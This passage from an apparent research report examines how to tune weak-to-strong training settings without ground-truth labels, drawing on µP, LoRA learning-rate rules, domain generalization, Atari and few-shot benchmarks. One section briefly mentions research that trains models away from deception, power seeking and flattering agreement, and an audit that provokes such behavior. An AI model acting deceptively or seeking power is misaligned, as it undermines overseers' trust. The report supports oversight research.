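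The team also can't work out the right penalty from the supervisor's predictions. The predictions have a total strength of 1.05 when the signal is 1 and the error is 0.05, but also when the signal is 0.7 and the error is 0.35. The best penalty is 0.05 in the first case and 0.35/0.7 = 0.5 in the second.

### Probe layer and other probe settings

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations, which can come from any layer. EleutherAI used layer 16 of Llama's 32 and tested two kinds of probe. One was logistic regression with an L2 (ridge) penalty of 0.01. The other gave each example the typical label of its *k* = 50 nearest neighbors, the training examples with the most similar activations. A larger *k* smooths out more of the supervisor's errors by averaging over more neighbors.

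The team then varied all three settings and compared the probes' AUC with that of the weak labels:

- **Layer:** middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones.
- **L2 penalty:** values around 0.01 worked best, on the datasets where logistic regression worked at all.
- **Number of neighbors:** on most datasets the probe got steadily worse as *k* increased, but on some it kept improving beyond 50.

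A middle layer and a penalty of 0.01 therefore look like reasonable values to keep fixed across tasks, while the best *k* depends on the dataset. The probes were still unreliable, occasionally beating the fine-tuned student but doing poorly on many datasets, and no combination of settings was clearly better than the original. The sweep scored probes against ground truth, so even tuning these three settings on ground-truth labels would probably not have made the probes reliable.

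### What a rule can use

The evidence above suggests which features of a task a frozen rule should use, but a team can measure only some of them on a target task:

| Feature of the task | Settings it affects | Measurable without the target's ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Stopping point | Yes |
| Class balance | Cutoff in the confidence term | Roughly, from the weak labels |
| Accuracy of the weak labels | Filtering threshold, regularization | No, though the supervisor's confidence may indicate it |
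| Structure of the errors | Stopping point, confidence weight | No |
| Complexity of the task | Stopping point | Only by judgment |
| What the student already knows | Stopping point, choice of method | Partly, from its answers before training |

A rule such as "stop earlier when there is more data" could carry over to a new task even when a fixed number of training steps would not, but a rule based on the supervisor's accuracy would require ground-truth labels for the new task.

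A team might use agreement between the supervisor and the untrained student as a substitute, because it can compute agreement from predictions alone. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two models' mistakes overlapped on 15 of the original language tasks, using 12 pairs of models. Students gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where the overlap was smaller. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the two models' difference in accuracy.

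However, their measure of overlap subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance, and this depends on their accuracies. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, it reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Suppose the team sees the models agree on 80% of questions. If the models' accuracies are 70% and 60%, they would agree on 54% by chance, and κ is 0.57, so their mistakes overlap heavily. If their accuracies are 90% and 85%, chance agreement is 78% and κ is only 0.09.

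Better use of unlabeled data cannot fully remove this problem. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. In the first, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels has a squared error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second, the student's error is 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25. Any rule that uses only unlabeled data must make the same choice in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. Their proof covers linear students, but the obstacle comes from not having the correct answers, not from linearity.

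Li and Cai also show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose between options, though halving the difference between the options roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion after its results varied widely between tasks and model sizes. It argued that people supervising superhuman models would need a "validation set" with a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision. Proxy tasks can play that role if the supervisor makes similar mistakes on them and on the target, but researchers have to judge that similarity without seeing the target's answers.

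## Which settings carry over from small models to large ones?

Learning rates carry over fairly well if the team rescales them by a known rule. No such rule exists for the settings that limit how closely a student imitates its supervisor. Some of these settings can look harmful on small students but be very useful on large ones.

The protocol allows a team to try every candidate on the proxy tasks, but this is hardest to do with the large models that people most want to supervise, because the compute needed for a training run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With the compute for one run on a large student, a team can try about 100 candidates on a student 100 times smaller. It will therefore want to choose settings on small students, and those settings then have to work on a larger model as well as on a new task.

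### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The best-developed way to move settings between model sizes is the maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for changing a network's initial weights and learning rates as its width (the number of units in each layer) changes. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned it into a tuning technique in *Tensor Programs V*.

Without such rules, the best learning rate changes with the model's width. Yang and colleagues trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

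The drift comes from how each unit sums the signals from all *n* units in the previous layer. The initial weights are random, so these signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as √*n*, which the usual initialization allows for. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as *n*. A step size that suits a narrow network is therefore too large for a wide one.

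A tiny network shows the effect. It has one input *x*, *n* hidden units and one output, *f*(*x*) = *V*ᵀ*Ux*, where *U* and *V* are lists of *n* weights. In the standard setup, the initial weights in *U* have variance 1 and those in *V* have variance 1/*n*. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes *V* to *V* + θ*U* and *U* to *U* + θ*V*, where θ depends on the training example. Multiplying this out gives the change in the output:

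$$\text{change in } f(x) = \theta x\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^2\Big) + \theta^2 x \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i V_i.$$

The first sum, which comes from the update to *V*, has *n* terms that average 1, so it is about *n*. A single step therefore moves the output about 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would control this sum, but it would also shrink the second sum, which comes from the update to the input layer *U* and is only about 1. The input layer would then barely learn.

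µP gives each layer its own rate. In this example *V* gets a rate of 1/*n* and *U* a rate of *n*, and the initial variance of *V* falls to 1/*n*². The update to *V* then contributes θ × (1/*n*) × *n* = θ, and the update to *U* contributes θ × *n* × (1/*n*) = θ. Neither depends on the width any longer.

The rules differ for Adam, the optimizer that Yang and colleagues used for their language models. When the width quadruples, µP divides the learning rates of the hidden and output weights by four and keeps the rate of the input weights the same. It also divides the initial variance of the output weights by 16 instead of four, and changes the scaling inside attention layers. The best base learning rate then stays almost the same, so a team can find it on a narrow network and copy it to a wide one.

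Yang and colleagues tested this with a random search over several settings at once. For translation, these were the learning rate and two multipliers, one on the output layer and one inside attention.

| Tuned on | Settings copied to | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 4 million parameters | 40 million | Same as trying 5 candidates on the large model | Median translation score 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning |
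| BERT-style model, 13 million | BERT-large, 350 million | About one full training run of BERT-large | Test loss 1.683, against 1.731 with existing settings |
| GPT-3-style model, 40 million | 6.7 billion | 7% of the large model's training cost | Comparable to the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 |

On the translation and BERT models, copying settings without the µP rules made training diverge. The GPT-3 result is harder to attribute to µP, because the new model also used higher numerical precision and a different form of attention than the comparison run did.

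These results are for models trained from scratch. A weak-to-strong team starts from a pretrained model, so it can rescale the learning rates but not the initial weights. Yang and colleagues warn that their technique may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

They also define success by training loss, which is a bigger obstacle here. A weak-to-strong student has a low training loss when it closely reproduces its weak labels. A rule that preserves the best learning rate by this measure would help a large student imitate its supervisor as efficiently as a small one does, but that learning rate may not give the highest accuracy on ground truth.

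### Why regularization is harder to transfer

Yang and colleagues list regularization settings, including dropout and weight decay, among those their method does not transfer. The right amount of regularization depends on both dataset size and model size, so they see no reason to expect a rule based on model size alone to work.

Most settings specific to weak-to-strong training, such as early stopping, label filtering and the confidence term, act as regularizers because they keep the student from fitting all of its labels. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as additional regularization. The best values of these settings also depend on the supervisor's errors, which model size and dataset size don't capture.

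Yang and colleagues did not test weak labels, so the claim that these settings would transfer as badly as dropout is an inference. The best confidence weight might happen to be the same for small and large models, but µP gives no reason to expect that.

### Learning-rate rules for fine-tuning

More recent work covers fine-tuning directly, mostly with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama and Qwen families. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The factor may be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, though the evidence for this is preliminary.

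A team that tunes with LoRA to save compute and then fully fine-tunes its largest student would therefore have to lower the learning rate. Thinking Machines warns in its documentation that people often mistakenly keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

To find out how the best rate depends on size, Thinking Machines tried a range of rates on 14 models and fitted the formula

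$$\text{learning rate} = M \left(\frac{2000}{\text{hidden size}}\right)^{p},$$

where hidden size is a measure of width. (The published formula has a further constant for the overall scale only implicitly, so *M* here stands for the whole multiplier.) LoRA raised the multiplier by a factor of 9.8 and did not change the exponent *p*. But *p* was different for Llama and Qwen models. If it were 0.5 for one family and 1 for the other, quadrupling the hidden size would halve the best rate in the first case and quarter it in the second. A trend measured on one family is therefore a poor guide to another, which matters for weak-to-strong teams that mix them, as EleutherAI did.

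Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive rules similar to µP for LoRA. LoRA adds α*BA* to a weight matrix, where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices and α is a fixed multiplier. The rank *r* sets how thin they are. One of the two starts at random values and the other at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the unchanged model. The best learning rate depends on which one is random and on whether the multiplier shrinks with rank:

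| Setup | Best rate scales as | If rank quadruples | If width quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* random, α = 1 | 1/√(width × rank) | Halves | Halves |
| *A* random, α = 1/rank | 1/√width | No change | Halves |
| *B* random, α = 1 | 1/width | No change | Falls to a quarter |
| Full fine-tuning | 1/width | – | Falls to a quarter |

When *B* is initialized randomly and α is 1, LoRA follows the same rule as full fine-tuning. The best learning rates for the two also matched on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A team using this setup could tune the learning rate with LoRA and reuse it for full fine-tuning.

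The two studies differ on how the ratio between the best LoRA learning rate and the best full fine-tuning learning rate changes with model width. Thinking Machines started with *A* random and used a multiplier proportional to 1/rank. For that setup, the theory implies that the ratio should double when the width quadruples, but Thinking Machines found a ratio of about ten regardless of width. The theory relies on simplifications, such as a single trainable layer and a single training example, and Thinking Machines says it has no adequate explanation for its result. A team that needs the ratio for a much wider model should first measure it at two or three widths.

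Both studies evaluated learning rates mainly by how well the model fitted ordinary training data. Like µP, their rules are a good starting point for training a large student stably, but they don't determine how closely the student should follow flawed labels.

### The confidence term on small and large students

A setting tuned on small students could perform much worse than the alternative on large ones. Burns and colleagues found that adding the confidence term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on small students, so a team that tuned only on those students would have set the term's weight to zero. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, that choice would have left median PGR at about 0.25 instead of nearly 0.8, a transfer loss of roughly 0.55.

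The way the term works suggests a reason. It replaces each weak label with a mixture of the supervisor's and the student's answers:

$$\text{training target} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,\hat{y}.$$

Here *q* is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", ŷ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on the student's answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and the student leans toward "yes". With α = 0 the target is 0.10, so training pushes the student toward "no". With α = 0.5 the target is 0.55, which is almost neutral. With α = 0.75 it is 0.775, which clearly favors the student's answer. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to learn the task before its own answers counted for much.

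Favoring the student helps only if it is usually right when the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is. If the student's accuracy is *s*, the supervisor's is *u*, and they disagree on a share *d* of questions, then the student is right in a share

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s-u}{d}\right)$$

of the disagreements. Let them disagree on 20% of questions. A student that is two points more accurate than its supervisor is right in 55% of the disagreements, so the term reinforces wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If the student is 12 points more accurate, it is right in 80% of them. This would explain why the term becomes more useful as the gap between the models grows, and why a larger student might need a higher weight.

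Burns and colleagues tuned only on smaller models and still kept the term. Their models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and they held out only the largest, so the smaller models probably included some large enough to benefit from it.

The choice of when to stop training has a similar problem. Students overfitted to the weak labels mainly when they were much larger than their supervisors, so a team that studied only small differences in size would conclude that early stopping is unnecessary.

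It is hard to predict whether other regularization settings should be stronger or weaker for larger students. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them, which might suggest that they need less regularization. But larger students also have more correct knowledge to lose, so imitating the same number of errors may reduce their accuracy more.

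Whole methods can also look useless at small scale, which gives a team working with small models little reason to pursue them. Few-shot prompting, for example, puts a few labeled examples in the model's input instead of training it on them. On seven language tasks with correct labels, it was inaccurate at most model sizes but competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models. With weak labels in the prompt, it matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest students, although fine-tuning with the confidence term did better than both.

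A partial remedy is to pair a small student with an even smaller supervisor, which reproduces the size gap between the two without requiring a large student. But a very small supervisor may do no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues used a student with only about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, a modest gap compared with the widest ones Burns and colleagues studied.

### A method that failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4

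Wen and colleagues also applied one of their agents' best methods to a much larger student, Claude Sonnet 4. They used Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of human preferences about the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the original chat data, the method had reached a PGR of 0.78 with a 4-billion-parameter student.

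The method tries to correct the weak labels before the student trains on them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two chat answers is better, using several prompts and both orders of the answers, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the two using Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability for each label.
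4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to step 1, because the strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. For example, a weak label that favors answer A and is right 70% of the time gives odds of 7 to 3 for A. If the strong model gives B a probability of 55%, the combined odds are 7/3 × 45/55, or about 1.9 to 1, still for A. The strong model would have to give B more than 70% to change the label. If most of its preferences are close to 50%, the student trains on nearly the same labels as before.

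The researchers suspect that having the model answer with a single letter was the wrong way to ask. Letting it reason first, or scoring complete answers, might have produced stronger preferences, but they had not tried either. They also note that their agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents developed them.

This single attempt with one method changed the model, the dataset and the training system together, so it can't show that size was the cause. It is still a reason for caution about transfer. Wen and colleagues reported the best configuration they found rather than one copied from the small student, so poorly transferred settings are an unlikely explanation. The method depended on a signal that was strong in one experiment and weak in the other.

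### Fixes that did work on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) had more success. It used Claude agents to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and flattering agreement with users' mistakes. The agents worked on open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and had to improve several safety benchmarks without significantly reducing general ability.

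The researchers then ran one leading method for each behavior on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten methods still outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different family. For example, they moved a method against power seeking from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

The researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it is not a fully independent test. They had not made that choice using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behavior. On the larger models, the selected methods generally did better than the untrained baseline under Petri too.

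Transfer is probably easier in this task than in weak-to-strong training. The agents tuned against benchmark scores, so there was no weak supervisor whose errors a larger model might learn. About three quarters of the methods also built training data from the target model's own answers, so a larger model could produce its own version of the data. One human-designed method in the study deliberately regenerated the data for each new model and set its thresholds as proportions instead of fixed counts.

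The study's test was also weaker than requiring a small transfer loss, because a method passed if it still beat the untrained model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not report how much better a method would have done with settings tuned on the larger model. The change in model size was also much smaller than the 168-fold increase in parameters in the GPT-3 experiment.

They ran new searches for two much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, instead of transferring methods. Each search used 672 GPU-days (12 agents with eight GPUs each, for seven days). Searching again avoids the transfer problem, but it requires both the computing power and a trustworthy score on the large model. A weak-to-strong team has such a score only on its proxy tasks.

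### Fitting a trend over several sizes

Instead of copying a value from one small student, a team can tune several sizes and extend the trend. Suppose it finds these best confidence weights on its proxy tasks (the numbers are invented):

| Student's parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Copying the smallest student's weight would turn the term off. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.16 with each doubling of student size and predicts a weight of 0.65 for a student with 16 billion parameters. That is plausible, but the same line predicts 0.97 for 64 billion, and at that weight the student would train almost entirely on its own answers. The prediction is also sensitive to a single result. If the best weight at 8 billion had been 0.4, the line would predict 0.81 instead of 0.97.

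The team can test the trend by leaving out the largest size. A line through the first three points predicts 0.47 at 8 billion, close to the actual 0.5. This supports extending the line by one doubling, but is little evidence for extending it by three. A trend also can't predict an abrupt change, such as the sharp improvement in few-shot prompting among the largest models.

A trend is better judged by how much performance is lost by using its predictions than by how close they are to the best values. A prediction that is off by half does little harm if performance barely changes over that range. Thinking Machines scored each candidate formula for the learning rate by the loss a model would have at the predicted rate. However, the fit used all 14 models, so its accuracy on a new model is uncertain.

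A team with enough compute for a few runs on the large student can combine both approaches by searching widely on small students, then comparing a shortlist on the large one, still using proxy tasks. If the small student takes a hundredth of the compute to train, trying 100 candidates on it and three on the large one takes about as much compute as four large runs per task, instead of 100. The shortlist should include candidates, such as the confidence term, that do slightly worse than the best on small students but improve as the students grow.

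## How well has tuning on other tasks worked elsewhere in machine learning?

In image classification, settings chosen on other tasks have often come within about a percentage point of settings chosen with the test task's own answers, but on a few datasets they did 4 to 24 points worse. Reinforcement learning agents have often needed retuning for new games or different amounts of data. In language modeling, a recipe fixed on nine datasets set a record on 11 new tasks, although nobody measured how much tuning on each new task could have improved the results.

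### Domain generalization

Researchers in domain generalization face nearly the same problem as a weak-to-strong team, because they have labels for the domains they train on but not for the one they test on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings on seven image datasets. Two of these, leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection, correspond to leave-one-task-out and oracle tuning. The third, training-domain validation, picks the model that does best on held-back examples from the domains it trained on.

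The table gives the accuracy of the plain baseline, which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. The last column is the transfer loss of leave-one-domain-out.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Oracle minus leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% | 24.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.1 |
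| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 1.0 |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 3.8 |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% | −0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% | 6.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **67.0%** | **63.8%** | **68.9%** | **5.1** |

The median loss is only 1 point. Colored MNIST accounts for most of the average, and without it the loss falls to 2 points.

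Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in two colors. A digit's color helps predict its label, but the relationship is reversed in one of the three domains. When that domain is one of the two used for training, a model that learns the color rule from either training domain will do badly on the other, so leave-one-domain-out favors settings under which the model learns very little. This probably explains much of the 24-point loss.

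Leave-one-domain-out has another disadvantage. PACS has four domains, so researchers choose settings using models trained on two domains and then apply them to a model trained on three, for which the best settings may be different. Weak-to-strong teams can avoid this problem because each student learns a single task.

Training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out on average, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not conclude that it is the right method, and later work has not settled the question. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that models with high accuracy on the training domains often did poorly on the test domain, and attributed this to misleading correlations in the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain validation because it leaks no test information, but expresses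 doubt that it is the best guide. Setlur and colleagues cite a study by Koh and colleagues in which validation on different domains worked better.

The advantage of training-domain validation is unlikely to carry over to weak-to-strong experiments. In domain generalization, the validation labels were correct. The equivalent here is validation on weak labels, which come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error.

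### What happened to the claimed gains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran eight specialized methods under the same conditions as the baseline. The best of them beat the baseline by an average of 0.2 points with training-domain validation, 0.9 with leave-one-domain-out and 0.5 with oracle selection. On four datasets, the baseline beat the best published results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

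Better tuning was only one reason for this. The baseline also used a larger network and altered its training images more heavily than most earlier work had. The published gains were too small to persist when the network and training procedure changed. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that some of the competing methods might improve with the same techniques, so their results don't show that earlier researchers had tuned on test data.

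One method did have a large advantage, but only with oracle selection. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, which should help a model ignore color in Colored MNIST:

| How the settings were chosen | Baseline | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
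| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The search included settings under which the method worked well, but neither legitimate rule selected them. A weak-to-strong paper that reported only oracle results could present such a method as a large advance, even though a supervisor without ground truth would gain almost nothing from it.

### Atari games

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A standard benchmark consists of 57 Atari video games. Researchers commonly tune an agent's settings on three to five games and then use those settings on all 57, according to *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024). DQN, the agent that popularized deep reinforcement learning, used the same settings for every game. These settings worked well overall, although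 later researchers found games on which they worked poorly.

Settings that worked across games did not necessarily work with less training data. Researchers developed the Rainbow agent for the usual benchmark of 200 million video frames per game. Another team later introduced a benchmark with only 400,000 frames, on which its new method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the smaller amount of data, partly by updating its network after every step instead of every fourth step, and it beat SimPLe. The original comparison had mostly measured how badly Rainbow's settings suited a 500-fold reduction in data.

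### RL Unplugged

*RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) built the protocol into a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded behavior. A hospital or power plant might use this approach because letting an untrained agent experiment would be dangerous. Trying out 20 trained agents to compare settings would be just as dangerous, so the settings must be chosen using other evidence.

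The benchmark therefore allows researchers to test settings directly on some tasks and forbids it on others:

| Group of tasks | Tuning allowed | Tuning forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 9 | 37 |
| Control Suite (simple simulated bodies) | 5 | 4 |
| Locomotion (simulated humanoids and rodents) | 4 | 3 |

To make the nine Atari games representative, the team sorted all the games by difficulty and took every fifth one. For each algorithm and group of tasks, the team then found the setting with the best average score on the tuning tasks (the best median for Atari) and used that setting on the remaining tasks.

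On Atari, DQN's median score was significantly lower on the 37 games than on the nine, while two other algorithms, REM and IQN, showed no such drop. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that DQN is less robust to the choice of settings. That conclusion is reasonable, but the drop doesn't measure transfer loss, because the 37 games could be harder for DQN. Separating the two explanations would require tuning DQN on each of the 37 games as well.

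Gulcehre and colleagues also warn that direct testing favors methods with more settings to tune over methods that are more robust. Oracle tuning would do the same in a weak-to-strong comparison.

Researchers did not settle on this design. Three years later, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) still called the lack of a standard evaluation protocol a critical problem.

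### How consistent are the best settings?

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested transfer more directly, with about 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 kinds of setting for two agents, the retuned version of Rainbow and a variant of DQN, on 26 Atari games. They trained both agents on the small benchmark of 400,000 frames and on 40 million frames.

To summarize the results, they ranked the values of each setting by performance and measured how far each value's rank moved between conditions. Suppose three batch sizes rank 1, 2 and 3 in one game and 3, 2 and 1 in another. Their ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing each move by the largest possible move, 2, and averaging gives a score of 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes, and a high score suggests the setting needs retuning.

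They concluded that the best settings mostly carry over between the two agents, mostly do not carry over between amounts of data, and do not carry over between games. The ranking of batch sizes for the game Kangaroo, for example, was sometimes the reverse of the ranking for Gopher. One of the least consistent settings between amounts of data was a small constant in the Adam optimizer that mainly prevents numerical errors and that few researchers would think to retune.

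The scores depend on the number of conditions compared. The formula uses the highest and lowest rank that a value receives in any condition, and 26 games offer many more chances for an extreme rank than two agents do. If four values were ranked at random, the expected score would be about 0.42 for two conditions and almost 1 for 26. These figures change somewhat because values with overlapping results count as tied. The scores for transfer between agents were all below 0.5, but that alone is weak evidence of consistency. Scores would also be higher across games than across agents even if any two games agreed as well as the two agents do. The reversals between individual games are better evidence that games differ.

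Ranks also leave out the size of the loss. When a setting falls from first place to third, the agent may lose half its score or almost none of it. A weak-to-strong study that measured transfer loss in PGR would avoid both problems.

### Few-shot language learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that many few-shot learning papers claimed to use only a handful of labeled examples but chose prompts and settings using many more labels from the same task. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning, which is oracle tuning in this report's terms. They distinguished it from choosing settings on other datasets, which is the protocol this report covers, and from "true" few-shot learning, which uses only the few examples provided.

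They also doubted papers that claimed to have chosen settings by educated guess, without any validation data. The algorithms were so elaborate, they argued, that their designers had probably checked them against labeled examples at some point. The same doubt applies to weak-to-strong papers that don't state how the team chose its settings.

Perez and colleagues then measured how much the extra labels helped. One experiment used 41 sets of factual questions, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each set. Prompts chosen using five labeled examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts. Their gain over an average prompt was only 20% to 40% of the best prompt's gain.

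Another experiment used ADAPET, a fine-tuning method, on eight language tasks with 32 labeled examples each. To choose among 16 combinations of a stopping point and one other setting, the researchers tried two methods. One was cross-validation that held out examples instead of tasks. The other was a related method that measures how well a model predicts each group of examples after training on the earlier groups.

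| How the combination was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination, using the full validation set | 77.2 |
| Average over all 16 combinations | 73.9 |
| Predicting each group from earlier ones | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst combination | 69.4 |

Both methods did slightly worse than random choice would have on average. The best score is somewhat too high, as in any oracle search. Even so, without the extra labels, ADAPET's score fell below that of an older method it had appeared to beat.

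These results suggest that if a weak-to-strong team replaced proxy tasks with a few dozen target examples, labeled very carefully by experts, the sample would be nearly useless for choosing settings. A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggested that reliably beating a random choice would take several thousand examples. They recommended using data from other tasks as a more promising direction, but did not test it.

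### A fixed recipe for new language tasks

A year later, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) tried this approach in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They wanted a recipe, which they called T-Few, that anyone could apply to a new task without adjusting it. They developed it on nine datasets with a model of 3 billion parameters, then moved to a model with 11 billion without changing the recipe. It fixed the loss function, the small set of parameters to train, the number of training steps (1,000), the batch size (eight) and the learning rate (0.003).

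Liu and colleagues also kept the number of settings down. They added the three parts of their loss function together without weights, because a user with only a few labels would be unable to tune the weights.

The final test was *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of 11 practical text classification tasks. Each has 50 labeled training examples, no validation set and secret test labels, so a team can't tune on the test answers as it could with an ordinary dataset. T-Few became the first method to beat the human baseline:

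| Method | Accuracy on RAFT |
|---|---|
| T-Few | 75.8% |
| Human baseline | 73.5% |
| PET, the best earlier model | 69.6% |
| SetFit | 66.9% |
| GPT-3 | 62.7% |

Liu and colleagues made one exception to the fixed recipe, for a dataset of banking questions. They also reported 72.4% accuracy for the larger model on the nine original datasets, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3, but this comparison is less convincing because they had designed the recipe on those datasets.

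The result on RAFT shows that a frozen recipe can work very well on unfamiliar tasks, but not how much better it would have done if tuned on each task. That tuning might have raised the score to 77%, or to 85%. Other researchers cannot find out because RAFT's labels are secret, which is also what makes it a clean test.

The recipe's components also remained useful on the larger model, though they depended on one another. One component was training the added parameters on a mixture of other tasks before fine-tuning. With the complete loss function, skipping this step lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Without the two extra loss terms, the step seems to have hurt, since accuracy was 4.1 points below the full recipe with the step and 2.5 points below without it. A component that helps in one combination may therefore hurt in another, so a team that freezes a recipe should test and transfer it as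 a whole.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning methods train a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Setlur and colleagues used validation tasks to choose which saved copy of a model to keep, so in effect they used proxy tasks to decide when to stop training.

Tuning on validation tasks works well if they come from the same distribution as the test tasks. On a benchmark of shoe photographs where they did, the saved copies of the model ranked in a similar order on both groups of tasks. On benchmarks where the two groups contain different kinds of object, the rankings agreed less, and on two of the datasets they were only weakly related.

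In one run, accuracy on the validation tasks kept rising or held steady, while accuracy on the test tasks began to fall after the 30th pass through the data. Among the copies of the model saved after that point, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy was about −0.12, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The model was still learning features that helped it recognize the validation objects but not the test objects.

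The loss in accuracy was smaller than this correlation might suggest. It was around one percentage point on the one dataset for which Setlur and colleagues gave figures. Copies of a model saved late in training are often about equally accurate, so ranking them poorly doesn't necessarily lead to a very poor choice.

The best learning rate could also depend on the test tasks. For one method, a rate of 0.01 worked better on new tasks built from the training objects, while 0.005 worked better on unfamiliar objects. A team that tuned only on tasks with the training objects would have chosen the wrong rate for unfamiliar ones.

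Setlur and colleagues instead tried using new pictures of the training objects to select copies. This worked well on one dataset and badly on another, where accuracy on the training objects kept rising as accuracy on the test objects fell. As in domain generalization, neither kind of validation was always better.

### Which cases resemble weak-to-strong experiments?

Only some of these studies measured what researchers lost by not tuning on the test task:

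| Case | Where the settings came from | Loss compared with tuning on the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization, six datasets | Left-out domains | 2.0 points on average |
| Domain generalization, Colored MNIST | Left-out domains | 24.3 points |
| Meta-learning, one dataset | Validation tasks with other objects | 0.7 to 1.2 points |
| ADAPET, eight language tasks | 32 labels from the task itself | About 4 points |
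| RL Unplugged, Atari | Nine other games | Not measured, but DQN's score dropped |
| T-Few on RAFT | Nine other datasets | Not measured, but it beat the best earlier model by 6.2 points |

T-Few is the closest match to a weak-to-strong experiment on language tasks, because both involve briefly fine-tuning a pretrained model to classify text. Pretraining may make the choice of settings less critical, because the model has already learned much of what the task requires. Consistent with this, EleutherAI used a single recipe for 21 datasets, and the resulting models never did worse than the supervisor.

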